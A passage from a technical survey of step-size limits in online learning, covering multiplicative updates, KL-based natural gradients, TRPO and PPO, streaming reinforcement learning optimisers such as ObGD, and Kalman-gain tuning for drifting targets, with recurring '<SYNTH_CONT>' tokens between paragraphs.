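Kivinen and Warmuth compared the loss bounds that the two measures give, using a version of the multiplicative update that also allows negative weights. Suppose there are N = 1,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the sum of five of them. The bound on total squared loss is 5,000 for gradient descent and about 380 for the multiplicative update. If all 1,000 inputs matter equally but only one is non-zero in each example, the bound is 1,000 for gradient descent and about 15 million for the multiplicative update. In experiments on artificial data, each method did better in the kind of case where its bound was lower. The advantage shrinks when the data are noisy.

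Multiplicative steps can be slow to reverse. Suppose two weights start equal and the gradient favours the first in every round, shrinking the ratio of the second to the first by a factor of e^(−0.01). After 1,000 rounds, the second weight is about 0.000045. If the gradient then reverses, the weights take another 1,000 rounds to become equal again. Additive steps with the same learning rate would move each weight by 0.005 per round, so the weights would become equal again about 100 rounds after the second was at zero. Under the multiplicative rule, a weight of exactly zero stays at zero.

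Relative entropy and half the squared distance both belong to the Bregman divergences, a family that measures how far a convex function φ rises above its tangent:

D(v, w) = φ(v) − φ(w) − ∇φ(w)·(v − w)

Kulis and Bartlett's regret bounds for implicit updates cover this family. One member, the Itakura-Saito divergence, suits positive parameters because it depends only on the ratio v/w. With this divergence, an explicit step, which uses the tangent to the loss, can produce a negative parameter. For example, if w = 1, x = 1, y = 3 and η = 1, the explicit step gives 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The implicit step solves 1/v = 1 + (v − 3), which gives v ≈ 2.41.

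Changing the measure during the stream carries a further risk when distances have no upper bound. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2022) explain in *Parameter-free Mirror Descent* that the parameters can then move away from their starting point too quickly, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their method adds a penalty for the change in the measure, which pulls the parameters back towards the start.

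### Measuring the change in the model's probabilities

When a model outputs probabilities, the learner can measure a step by how much those probabilities change. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the old distribution and q the new one. This is relative entropy applied to the outputs instead of the weights.

For two possible outcomes, moving the probability of the first from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a KL divergence, KL(old‖new), of 0.020 nats, while moving it from 0.89 to 0.99 gives 0.169. The absolute change is 0.10 both times, but in the second case the probability of the other outcome falls by a factor of eleven, from 0.11 to 0.01. The divergence also depends on direction, and moving from 0.99 back to 0.89 gives 0.081.

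For small steps, KL divergence has a simple form. Let Δ be the change in the logarithm of an outcome's probability. The divergence is the average of −Δ under the old distribution. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of e^Δ is 1, and since e^Δ ≈ 1 + Δ + ½Δ², the average of −Δ is about half the average of Δ². For a small parameter change d, Δ ≈ ∇log p·d, which gives

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd, where F is the average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

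F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the output distribution responds to small changes in each parameter and each pair of parameters. If a linear model predicts a number with normally distributed error of variance 1, then F for a single input x is xxᵀ, and the KL divergence is half the squared change in the prediction. For this model, limiting the KL divergence on the current example limits the change in output, which is the quantity that NLMS controls.

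The approximation is accurate only for small moves. The next table shows its values for the same two moves, first with the probability p as the parameter and then with the score ln(p/(1 − p)), as in logistic regression.

| Move | Exact KL | Approximation, probability as parameter | Approximation, score as parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.307 |

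The exact divergence does not depend on how the model is parameterised. For the second move, the approximation is too low by a factor of three in one parameterisation and too high by a factor of nearly two in the other. A learner that uses F to set its limit therefore has to keep its steps small for the limit to be accurate.

### The natural gradient

With F in hand, the learner can look for the step that reduces the loss most for a given KL budget ε. To first order, a step d changes the loss by g·d, where g is the gradient. Minimising g·d + λ(½dᵀFd) gives d = −(1/λ)F⁻¹g, and spending the whole budget requires

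d = −√(2ε/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g

The direction −F⁻¹g is the negative natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari and collaborators pioneered. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) presents the customary derivation, in which the multiplier is one over the learning rate. The learning rate therefore again determines how strongly distance is penalized, now measured by KL divergence.

If the Fisher matrix is F = diag(100, 1), the first parameter affects the outputs much more strongly than the second. With gradient g = (1, 1) and a KL limit of ε = 0.005, the natural gradient step is about (−0.001, −0.0995) and reduces the loss by 0.100. A plain gradient step with the same KL divergence is (−0.00995, −0.00995) and reduces the loss by 0.020.

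Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that the method's steepest-descent property and independence from parameterisation hold exactly only as the step shrinks to zero. F is also too large to use directly in a big network, since a million parameters would need 10¹² entries, so practical versions approximate it. One common shortcut averages over the labels in the data instead of the labels the model predicts, and Martens finds the result considerably less useful. In the squared-loss case, the shortcut multiplies xxᵀ by the squared error, so when the error is 0.1, the measure of movement is 100 times too small.

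A single example brings another difficulty, because xxᵀ has no inverse when there is more than one parameter. Practical methods add a damping constant δ to the diagonal. For the squared loss, where g = ex, the damped step is

−(xxᵀ + δI)⁻¹ex = −ex/(‖x‖² + δ)

which is NLMS with μ = 1. So for linear regression on one example at a time, the damped natural gradient, NLMS and the implicit step all coincide. They differ once F averages over many inputs or the model stops being linear.

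### KL limits on a policy: TRPO and PPO

Reinforcement learning widely uses KL limits. The learner uses rewards to improve a policy, which is a model that gives the probability of each action in each state. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state. The size of a policy change matters because data collected under the old policy become a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently.

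*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) states the theory's lower bound on the new policy's performance as an estimated gain minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state. C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so a divergence of 0.01 subtracts 396 times the largest advantage from the guarantee. The bound can therefore justify only very small steps.

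*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, replaces the penalty with a KL limit that the user sets, and it limits the average divergence over states instead of the largest. As *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, TRPO solves for the step by approximating the objective to first order and the constraint to second order, which gives the natural-gradient problem above. In experiments, the average limit performed about as well as a limit on every state. However, an average limit still lets the policy change a lot in rarely visited states, which is a problem for retention. With a limit of 0.01, the policy could change by a divergence of 10 in a state that accounts for one visit in 1,000 if it stayed the same in the others.

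TRPO's constrained problem is costly on large tasks, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a cheaper substitute, PPO. Let r be the new probability of a sampled action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip replaces any r outside the interval with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50 gains nothing from rising above 0.60. An action that starts at 0.89 would have to reach 1.068 before clipping applied, which is impossible. Its term in the objective therefore rewards a move to 0.99, at more than eight times the KL cost.

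Clipping also removes only the incentive to move further. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that it limits neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. Updates for other examples can still push r outside the interval through shared parameters. Because r = 1 at the old policy, the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. PPO takes many steps from one batch, so clipping affects the later ones, but it has no effect on an online learner that takes a single step per example and then resets the reference to its current parameters.

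A limit on probability changes can also use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states the guarantee in these terms. The square of total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so a KL limit of 0.02 keeps total variation at or below 0.1. Both moves in the table have a total variation of 0.1, so a total-variation limit would treat them the same, while a KL limit of 0.05 would allow the first and forbid the second.

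### What a limit promises about earlier examples

All these measures describe the current step. Their effect on an earlier example depends on how the model's output there responds to the same parameters. Write f(x) for the output on x and ∇f(x) for its gradient with respect to the parameters. A small step d changes the output on another input x′ by about ∇f(x′)·d. A gradient step on x with squared loss is d = −ηe∇f(x), so

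change in f(x′) ≈ −ηe ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

This first-order interference formula becomes exact in a linear model, where ∇f(x) is x itself, and gives the results in the two-parameter example with A and B. When the inner product is positive, the update moves both outputs in the same direction, which helps if the errors on x and x′ have the same sign and hurts if they have opposite signs. When the inner product is zero, there is no interference to first order.

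A Euclidean limit ρ doesn't constrain this angle, but it does bound the worst case. The output on x′ changes by at most ρ times the largest length of ∇f(x′) within the ball of radius ρ around the current parameters. In a linear model that length is always ‖x′‖, so the bound is ρ‖x′‖. In a network the length can vary, and the gradient at the current parameters can badly underestimate the change. Suppose a network's output is 10·max(0, w·x′), with a single parameter w = −0.05 and x′ = 1. The output and its gradient are both 0, so the formula predicts no interference. A step of 0.1 takes w to 0.05 and the output to 0.5. If the fixed factor were 100 instead of 10, the same step would take the output to 5.

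Limits on how much the output changes have the opposite trade-off. The table below compares a step of fixed length 0.1 with an NLMS step that reduces an error from 1 to 0.9. The model is linear, the earlier example has input (1, 1), and all changes are given as absolute values.

| Current input | Fixed length: change on current example | Fixed length: change on earlier example | NLMS: change on current example | NLMS: change on earlier example |
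|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0) | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (100, 0) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The fixed-length step protects the earlier example equally well in all three rows but handles the current one badly in the first and last. NLMS controls the current example perfectly but severely damages the earlier one when the current input is small. A learner that needs both kinds of control can take the NLMS step and shorten it whenever its length exceeds a set radius.

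A KL limit has a related weakness, because it protects predictions only on the inputs it averages over. In the natural-gradient example, the current data barely depended on the second parameter, so F penalized movement there very little. Suppose the output is linear in the two parameters and an earlier example had input (0, 10). The plain gradient step changes the prediction on that example by about 0.1, while the natural step changes it by about 1, with the same KL on the current data. Fisher-weighted anchors are based on computing F on the earlier data instead, which penalizes that movement heavily.

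## Updating a deep network from a single example

When a deep network learns from one example at a time, an occasional extreme gradient isn't averaged with others. Suppose one gradient in 256 is 100 times as large as the rest and all of them point the same way. The average over a batch of those 256 examples is about 1.4 times the normal gradient size, but a learner that takes the same examples one at a time makes one step 100 times as long as the others.

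Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a bad step also harms later updates because the policy collects the data for them. For example, a simulated robot that falls over after a bad update then collects data only about lying on the floor. Standard methods store past experience in a replay buffer or collect it in batches, and average the gradient over many examples. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) cut the buffer and the batch to one example for three such methods, PPO, SAC (which learns a policy from replayed data) and DQN (which learns the value of each action from replayed data). These versions performed poorly on simulated robots and Atari games. An older method that learns from one example at a time diverged on the robots even at a learning rate of 10⁻¹¹.

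### Values, errors and traces

A value function V(s) estimates the discounted sum of future rewards from state s under the current policy. When the learner moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it can compare its old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If γ = 0.99, V(s) = 10, r = 1 and V(s′) = 12, the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) is 2.88, so the old estimate was too low. The simplest correction is w′ = w + ηδ∇V(s). Because V(s′) depends on the same parameters, the update moves the target as well as the prediction. An actor-critic method also uses δ to estimate the advantage of the action it just took. The critic uses δ to correct V, and the actor uses it to make that action more or less likely.

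An eligibility trace spreads each error δ over recently visited states without storing them. It is a decaying sum of gradients, z ← γλz + ∇V(s), where λ is between 0 and 1, and the update becomes w′ = w + ηδz. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about 10% of its original weight. If successive gradients are alike, the trace grows to nearly five times the size of one gradient, and the step grows with it.

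### Overshooting-bounded gradient descent

Elsayed and colleagues limit the step by asking whether it overshoots, meaning that it changes the sign of the error on the example that caused it. Let δ₊ be the TD error on the same transition after the update. The effective step size is the fraction of the error that the update removes:

ξ = (δ − δ₊)/δ

A value above 1 means that the update overshot. A learner could try a step, recompute the error and shrink the step until ξ falls below a chosen maximum, such as 0.05, but every trial needs another pass through the network. Overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD) uses a bound instead. To first order,

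ξ ≈ ηz·(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′))

If no entry of the bracket is larger than 1 in absolute value, ξ is at most η‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the trace. Elsayed and colleagues justify that condition by arguing that neighbouring states have similar gradients. They then add a safety factor κ > 1 and a term that tightens the limit for large errors:

η ← min(η, 1/(κ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁))

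The suggested starting value of η is 1, with κ = 2 for the critic and 3 for the actor. Multiplying the new η by |δ|‖z‖₁ gives the sum of the absolute parameter changes, which is at most min(|δ|, 1)/κ. For the critic, this sum never exceeds 0.5, however large the error or the trace. The limit is the same for an error of 100 as for an error of 1, which protects the network from an unusually large reward. If a total change of 0.5 is spread evenly over a million parameters, its Euclidean length is 0.0005.

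Sharifnassab and colleagues point out that the overshooting test can miss a large change in the prediction. Suppose V has one parameter and a gradient of 10 at both s and s′, with γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and no trace from earlier steps. ObGD with κ = 2 moves the parameter by 0.5, which raises V(s) by 5, five times the error. V(s′) also rises by 5, so the TD error falls only from 1 to 0.95, and the step looks small by the test.

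The rule worked well in practice when Elsayed and colleagues combined it with four other measures: scaling rewards, normalising observations, normalising the inputs to each layer's activation function (layer normalisation), and starting with most weights at zero so that different inputs share fewer active weights. They used the same settings for every task. Their actor-critic, Stream-AC, learned from fewer examples than batch PPO on three of four simulated robot tasks, including a humanoid. On two tasks with a simulated dog, it kept improving for 20 million steps, while SAC diverged. Their value-based version, which learns to play Atari games from one frame at a time, beat DQN in nine games and trailed it in six after 200 million frames.

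Replacing ObGD with a well-tuned Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, stopped Stream-AC from improving. Removing the scaling of rewards and observations had the same effect. ObGD's step rule was therefore necessary but not sufficient for stable learning on these tasks.

The tasks stayed the same during training, but the data changed as the policy improved. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that ObGD may also reduce forgetting, because it shrinks large updates that could interfere with other inputs, but they did not test this.

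### Choosing the change in output first

Sharifnassab and colleagues choose how much the output should change and then solve for the learning rate. Let y be the output to control, d the direction of the update and Δ the intended change. A step of ηd changes y by about η∇y·d, so

η = Δ/(∇y·d)

For a value estimate without a trace, y = V(s) and d = δ∇V(s). Removing a fraction μ of the error δ requires Δ = μδ, which gives η = μ/‖∇V(s)‖². This is the NLMS step with the network's gradient in place of the input. In the one-parameter example above, with μ = 0.1, the parameter moves by 0.01 and V(s) rises by 0.1.

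With a trace, one step changes the predictions for a whole run of earlier states. Sharifnassab and colleagues therefore limit the combined change over recent states, giving older states less weight. They bound that change with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the actual change is usually smaller than intended. They also scale each parameter's step by its recent gradients, as Adam does. Dividing by the squared length of the trace would make the step smaller after a long run of similar gradients. With λ = 0.8 and γ close to 1, it would be about a fifth as large as the step for a single gradient.

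A policy has no target value, so the actor controls the change in the log-probability of the action it just took. The intended change is μA/Ā, where A is the estimated advantage and Ā is a running average of its absolute size. With μ = 0.01, a typical update raises or lowers the action's probability by about 1% of its current value. For small steps, μ therefore sets the usual size of the KL step, but not its maximum. An action with ten times the typical advantage gets ten times the change, and the only limit is that errors are clipped at 20 times their long-run root mean square.

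Choosing η from the action also changes the average direction of learning. Suppose a policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the two are equally good. If the critic's estimate is too low, both actions look better than average by the same amount b. Ordinary policy-gradient steps would cancel on average, but the normalised steps favour the common action, because the gradient of its log-probability is smaller and the rule compensates with a bigger step. For a policy with one score parameter, the average step in that parameter is proportional to 0.9b/0.1 − 0.1b/0.9, or about 8.9b. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge that the direction can change, but it did not hinder learning in their experiments.

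Intentional AC, an actor-critic method, did better than Stream-AC on most simulated robot tasks. The table shows average returns over 30 runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Intentional AC | Stream-AC | Intentional AC, no reward scaling | Stream-AC, no reward scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 4,898 | 5,423 | 558 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 4,830 | 3,986 | 573 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,113 | 2,094 | 295 |
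| Humanoid | 6,227 | 4,920 | 5,534 | 1,011 |

Intentional AC's gain over Stream-AC was modest on most of these tasks when both methods had every stabilising measure, but very large without reward scaling. One likely reason is that ObGD limits the step for errors above 1. If rewards are in the hundreds, almost every error gets the same short step, so the critic needs a very long time to reach values of the right size. Intentional AC still depends on the other measures. Without normalised observations, its return on Humanoid fell from 6,227 to 718, and without layer normalisation it did slightly worse than Stream-AC on Ant.

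The first-order calculation was accurate in these networks. Sharifnassab and colleagues switched off the traces, trained for 5 million steps on three tasks and divided the actual change in the output by the intended one. The 1st and 99th percentiles of this ratio stayed between 0.94 and 1.04 for the policy and between 0.87 and 1.08 for the value estimate. These percentiles leave out the most extreme 2% of updates, or 100,000 per run. The full method uses traces, for which the step rule is more conservative.

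Like NLMS with small inputs, the rule can take a long step when the gradient at the current state is small. Such a step can disturb other states while the measured ratio, which describes only the current state, stays at 1. Sharifnassab and colleagues list this as an open problem. They tried a safeguard, which did not help on their benchmarks, and suggest capping η at 1 as a backstop. For a gradient of length 0.05, an error of 1 and μ = 0.1, the cap would reduce the step length from 2 to 0.05, but it would also reduce the change at the current state from 0.1 to 0.0025.

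The intended change still needs tuning in some cases. On a task where a simulated finger turns an object, learning was unstable in many runs with the shared settings but improved substantially with smaller values of μ.

### When consecutive examples push the same way

Neither rule limits how far the parameters can move over many steps. ObGD lets the critic's parameters change by up to 0.5 at each step, summed over all parameters. Over 1.5 million steps in the same direction, that adds up to 750,000, enough to move every parameter of a 200,000-parameter network by 3.75. In Stream-AC, the non-zero weights in a layer with 256 inputs start between about −0.06 and 0.06.

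In practice, steps partly cancel, but they align more closely in a stream because consecutive examples resemble each other. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, describe networks that overfit to recent experience for this reason. They added a second loss, which trains the network to predict its own future internal representations, and removed the part of each of its gradients that pointed along the running average of earlier ones and would otherwise accumulate. This improved learning in two methods that use ordinary gradient steps, but the second loss was incompatible with the ObGD-based learner until they also removed its conflict with the main update. A step size chosen for one loss may not suit a second loss that shares the same weights.

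### Robots whose world changes

Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, tested these optimisers on an abrupt change of task. They pretrained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, using batch PPO with many simulations in parallel. The robot then learned from one example at a time for 500,000 steps. After that, one leg stopped responding, the goals moved to a different area, or the floor became slippery, and the robot continued learning for another 1.5 million steps. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused learning and measured the success rate over 50 attempts.

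They compared Adam, ObGD and AdaptiveObGD, which also scales each parameter's step by its recent updates. They ran AdaptiveObGD alone, with layer normalisation, and with continual backpropagation, which reinitialises the least useful units to counter loss of plasticity. The table gives the highest success rate after the change, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Broken leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
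|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch PPO | 41% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Adam, one example at a time | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| ObGD | 94% | 81% | 42% |
| AdaptiveObGD | 97% | 66% | 37% |
| AdaptiveObGD, continual backpropagation | 92% | 60% | 34% |
| AdaptiveObGD, layer normalisation | 86% | 85% | 68% |

Each of these figures is the best of 150 noisy evaluations in a run, so they overstate what the robot could do reliably. With layer normalisation, for example, average success over the whole adaptation period was 44% for the moved goals and 28% for the slippery floor. The Adam version also had no eligibility trace, so its poor result reflects more than the choice of optimiser. The network with layer normalisation came from a separate pretraining run.

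The two weakest learners in the table show the effect of too tight a limit. Vitchutripop and colleagues tuned Adam until the policy no longer collapsed severely during the 500,000 steps without a change. They tuned batch PPO to be stable there too, while leaving it room to recover. Both then adapted poorly. When they dropped the unchanged period for PPO and raised its learning rate, its peak on the broken leg rose from 41% to 49%, still about half of what ObGD reached.

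ObGD's success rate was also less steady. On the broken leg, it changed by an average of 12 percentage points between successive evaluations, compared with 7 for AdaptiveObGD. If a fixed policy succeeds 75% of the time, two evaluations of 50 attempts each would differ by about 7 points on average by chance. So AdaptiveObGD's fluctuation could be mostly measurement noise, while ObGD's policy probably did change between evaluations.

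Results were weaker for robots that handle objects, where bounding the step prevented neither early divergence nor a later decline in success. With the original settings, every policy was prone to diverge quickly even before the task changed, so Vitchutripop and colleagues had to tune κ extensively for each method. A robot arm pushing a cube towards a moved goal peaked at 78% success with layer normalisation, then fell to around 20%. Other methods peaked at 40% to 50% and also declined. A humanoid with some joints stuck or stiff reached at most 25% when carrying a box, compared with 8% for the pretrained policy.

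The study measured only how well the robot used earlier learning to adapt. It did not test forgetting, which would have meant repairing the leg after 1.5 million steps and checking whether the robot could still walk normally. While the task was unchanged, performance fell most with continual backpropagation, which is a small hint about retention, although this variant was the first to recover noticeably after the goals moved. None of the other reinforcement learning experiments described here retested an old task after training on a new one. They support using bounded steps to learn without diverging on many benchmarks, but provide almost no evidence about how much a network retains.

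### A normalised step for a memory inside a network

The same kind of step can update a sequence model's memory as it reads. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, stores information about every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and compares each new token with all of it, so it needs more memory and computation as the text gets longer. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed-size memory, a matrix S that changes after each token. Ordinary training sets the rest of the network.

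For each token, the network supplies a list of numbers x computed from the previous token and a target v computed from the current one. S predicts v from x, and the update reduces the squared error, plus a penalty ½c‖S‖² on the size of the memory:

S′ = (1 − ηc)S + ηx(v − Sᵀx)ᵀ, with η = μ/(‖x‖² + c + ε)

With c = 0, this is NLMS applied to each output of the memory, with ε as the small constant in the denominator. The network also learns to set μ, which controls how much the new pair changes S, and c, which controls how quickly the whole memory decays.

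Zhang and colleagues show that each step lowers the loss on the current pair, including the penalty. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and here L = ‖x‖² + c. For any step with 0 < η < 2/L, the loss falls by at least

½η(2 − ηL)‖∇ℓ‖²

where ∇ℓ is the gradient before the step. The proof puts the gradient step into the standard upper bound for a smooth function. With c = ε = 0, the loss falls by a fraction μ(2 − μ), so μ = 0.5 removes 75% of it and μ = 1 removes all of it. μ = 1.5 also removes 75%, but flips the sign of the error. The lemma therefore allows the overshooting that ObGD tries to prevent, as long as the error still gets smaller.

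The guarantee covers one pair at a time, and Zhang and colleagues note that it does not guarantee a steady fall in the total loss over the sequence. An earlier pair can fade through interference when a new x overlaps with its own, and a memory with 64-dimensional inputs can hold at most 64 that do not overlap. Stored associations also shrink by the factor 1 − ηc at each token. At ηc = 0.01, an association that no later update reinforces keeps about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. Setting c to zero removes this shrinkage but not the interference.

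One version addresses the first problem by rehearsing a few recent examples. It takes each step on the average loss over a sliding window of pairs and divides the step by the largest curvature of that average, so a longer window does not automatically produce longer steps. Rehearsal does not protect old associations outside the window.

Versions of the memory were competitive in language modelling, and they extrapolated better to longer sums on addition problems with varying numbers of digits. Both tests evaluate the whole model's predictions, and a well-trained network can learn to store in memory only what later tokens will need, so neither test measures how long a given association survives.

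## Setting the limit when the target drifts

If the learner won't be tested on old examples, the only reason for a tight limit is to average out noise. The best limit then depends on how fast the target moves and how noisy the examples are. For a model with a single parameter, there is an exact formula for the best limit.

### A target that wanders

Let θ be the best value of the parameter. It follows a random walk, changing before each round by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The learner never sees θ. It sees y, which is θ plus independent noise of variance r, and it updates

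w ← w + a(y − w)

The gain a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the observed error that the step removes. For this model, the gain is η for a gradient step on the squared loss, μ for NLMS, and η/(1 + η) for the implicit step.

Let e = w − θ be the learner's true error when it makes a prediction. After the update and the next change in θ, the error is

e_next = (1 − a)e + a × (noise) − (change in θ)

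The three terms are independent, so their variances add up. In the steady state, e_next has the same variance P as e, which means that P = (1 − a)²P + a²r + q, and therefore

P = (a²r + q) / (a(2 − a))

This variance has two parts. The noise error, ar/(2 − a), comes from following wrong observations and grows with the gain. The lag error, q/(a(2 − a)), comes from target movement the learner has not yet caught up with and shrinks as the gain grows. The table gives both for r = 1 and q = 0.01, which means the target typically moves 0.1 per round and the observations are typically off by 1.

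| Gain a | Noise error | Lag error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.508 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.347 |

Halving the gain from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the total by 22%, and doubling it to 0.2 raises the total by 32%. Cutting it to 0.01 makes the total almost five times as large.

### The Kalman gain

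Setting the slope of P with respect to a to zero gives ra² + qa − q = 0, so the best gain is

a = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / (2r)

or about 0.095 in the example. When drift is slow, this is close to √(q/r). An estimate of q that is wrong by a factor of four therefore changes the gain only by about a factor of two, and a rough idea of the drift is enough to get near the minimum.

The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, reaches the same number by another route. It keeps track of the variance P of its own error and picks the gain that minimises the variance after the update, (1 − a)²P + a²r. The solution is

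K = P / (P + r)

The gain K is large when the filter is unsure of its estimate and small when the measurement is unreliable. Once P has settled at 0.105, K is 0.105/1.105, or 0.095. If a system's dynamics and noise do not change, engineers can compute this final gain in advance. *Neural-Enhanced Micro-Kalman Filtering for Satellite Tracking* (2026) uses a precomputed gain to avoid recalculating the variances at every step, with comparable accuracy after the initial phase.

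The Kalman gain also explains what the penalty in a proximal update should be. With η = P/r, the proximal update minimises

(v − w)²/(2P) + (v − y)²/(2r)

The first term divides its squared distance by the variance of the old parameter's error, and the second divides its squared distance by the variance of the new observation's error. The penalty on movement should therefore be large when the old parameter is more reliable than the new example. In the running example, the best η is about 0.105.

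### Proportional steps and hard caps

A learner with a fixed gain recovers from a large jump in the target much faster than one with a hard cap on its steps. Suppose the target jumps by 10 and observations are noiseless. With a gain of a = 0.1, the gap to the target falls below 0.1 after 44 examples. With a cap of 0.05 on each step, the parameter needs at least 200 examples to reach the target. The squared errors during recovery add up to about 530 with the fixed gain and 6,700 with the cap.

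In return, a single reading that is off by 100 moves the capped learner by 0.05, against 10 for the proportional one.

A cap larger than nearly all ordinary steps can provide much of this protection while slowing the learner only a little. In the steady state with a = 0.1, the steps have a standard deviation of about 0.105. If the noise and drift are normally distributed, a cap of 0.05 shortens about 63% of the steps, so it slows the learner even when nothing unusual happens. A cap of 0.4 shortens fewer than one in 5,000. With the 0.4 cap, the learner gets within 0.1 of the target 51 examples after the jump of 10, compared with 44 without a cap, and the reading that is off by 100 moves it by 0.4.

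### Running averages and forgetting factors

If the target never moves, the best gain shrinks over time. The average of t observations has error variance r/t, and a learner can compute this average one example at a time with a gain of 1/t. A Kalman filter that starts with no knowledge of θ and assumes q = 0 produces these gains.

When the target does move, the same rule fails. Averaging all the observations so far gives an error variance, for the next prediction, of

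r/t + q(t + 1)(2t + 1)/(6t)

The second term grows roughly as qt/3. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the total falls to about 0.12 after 17 examples and then rises, reaching 3.3 after 1,000 and 33 after 10,000. By the thousandth example the gain is 0.001, so if the target jumps, the learner needs another 1,000 examples to close half the gap, compared with seven at a constant gain of 0.1.

A shrinking gain is still useful at the start, when the learner has seen little or no data. With q = 0.01, the Kalman gains for the first three examples are 1, 0.50 and 0.34, almost the same as 1/t. They then level off, reaching 0.099 by the twentieth example and approaching 0.095 after that.

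A forgetting factor produces a similar pattern without estimates of q or r. The learner gives an observation that is k rounds old a weight of λ^k, with λ slightly below 1, and uses the weighted average. It only has to keep the total weight N:

N ← λN + 1, then a = 1/N

With λ = 1, N counts the examples and the gain is 1/t. With λ = 0.905, N levels off at about 10.5 and the gain at 0.095, so the estimate depends mostly on the last few dozen examples. Shames and Farokhi, in *Online Stochastic Convex Optimization*, instead average gradients over a sliding window of the most recent time steps. The data in an n-step window are (n − 1)/2 steps old on average, and the paper's bound on the gradient error grows by exactly the drift over that many steps. The noise term in the bound does not shrink as the window gets longer, so the bound includes the added error from drift but not the noise reduction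 from averaging.

Forgetting factors can discard too much old data when a model has many parameters and each example informs only some of them. Suppose a price forecaster has a separate parameter for each product and discounts all its data by λ = 0.905 every round. If one product has no sales for 50 rounds, the total weight of its old prices falls from 10.5 to about 0.07. The gain for its next price is then 0.93, so one noisy observation almost replaces the old estimate. A Kalman filter with q = 0.01 would use a gain of about 0.37, because under a random walk the variance of the old estimate grows only linearly with time.

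### Drift that keeps its direction

A random walk often doubles back, which limits how far the learner falls behind. A target that moves by v in the same direction every round is harder to follow. Without noise, the learner's lag settles at v/a, where its step (a times the lag) equals v. If v = 0.1 and a = 0.1, the learner stays one unit behind. A learner with a hard cap smaller than v can never keep up. With v = 0.06 and a cap of 0.05, the lag grows by 0.01 every round.

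*K-GMRF* (2026), on tracking a rotating covariance matrix, proves that this lag is inevitable for any method that doesn't estimate the target's velocity, because such a method moves only when it has an error to correct. Adding a velocity estimate removes the lag when the rotation is constant and the observations are noiseless. If the target follows a random walk, a velocity estimate cannot help, because past changes don't predict the next one.

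Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a guarantee that holds for any pattern of movement. If W is the sum of the squared changes in the target over T rounds and the learner observes the target with independent noise, its total expected squared error is at most

(initial error)²/a + arT/(2 − a) + W/a²

The middle term is the earlier noise error summed over T rounds, and the last term is the lag. For a target moving at constant velocity v, W/T is v² and the bound gives the exact lag per round, (v/a)². For a random walk, when the gain is small, the true lag is smaller than the bound by a factor of about 2/a.

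The gain that minimises a simplified version of this bound is (2W/(rT))^(1/3), a cube root rather than the square root found for the random walk. In the running example it is 0.27, almost three times the Kalman gain. The table compares the steady-state squared error of the two gains when the target moves by about 0.1 per round.

| Gain | Random direction each round | Same direction every round |
|---|---|---|
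| 0.095 | 0.105 | 1.155 |
| 0.27 | 0.178 | 0.293 |

The larger gain raises the error by 70% if the target wanders, but cuts it by 75% if the target keeps moving in one direction.

Khodadadian also shows that, for normally distributed noise and moderate drift, no method can improve on the worst-case error of the tuned constant gain by more than a constant factor, even with access to the whole stream before estimating anything. The upper bound on the tuned gain's error and the lower bound for any method grow in the same way with the noise, the drift and the length of the stream, but their constants are 2 and 1/4,096, a gap of about 8,000 times.

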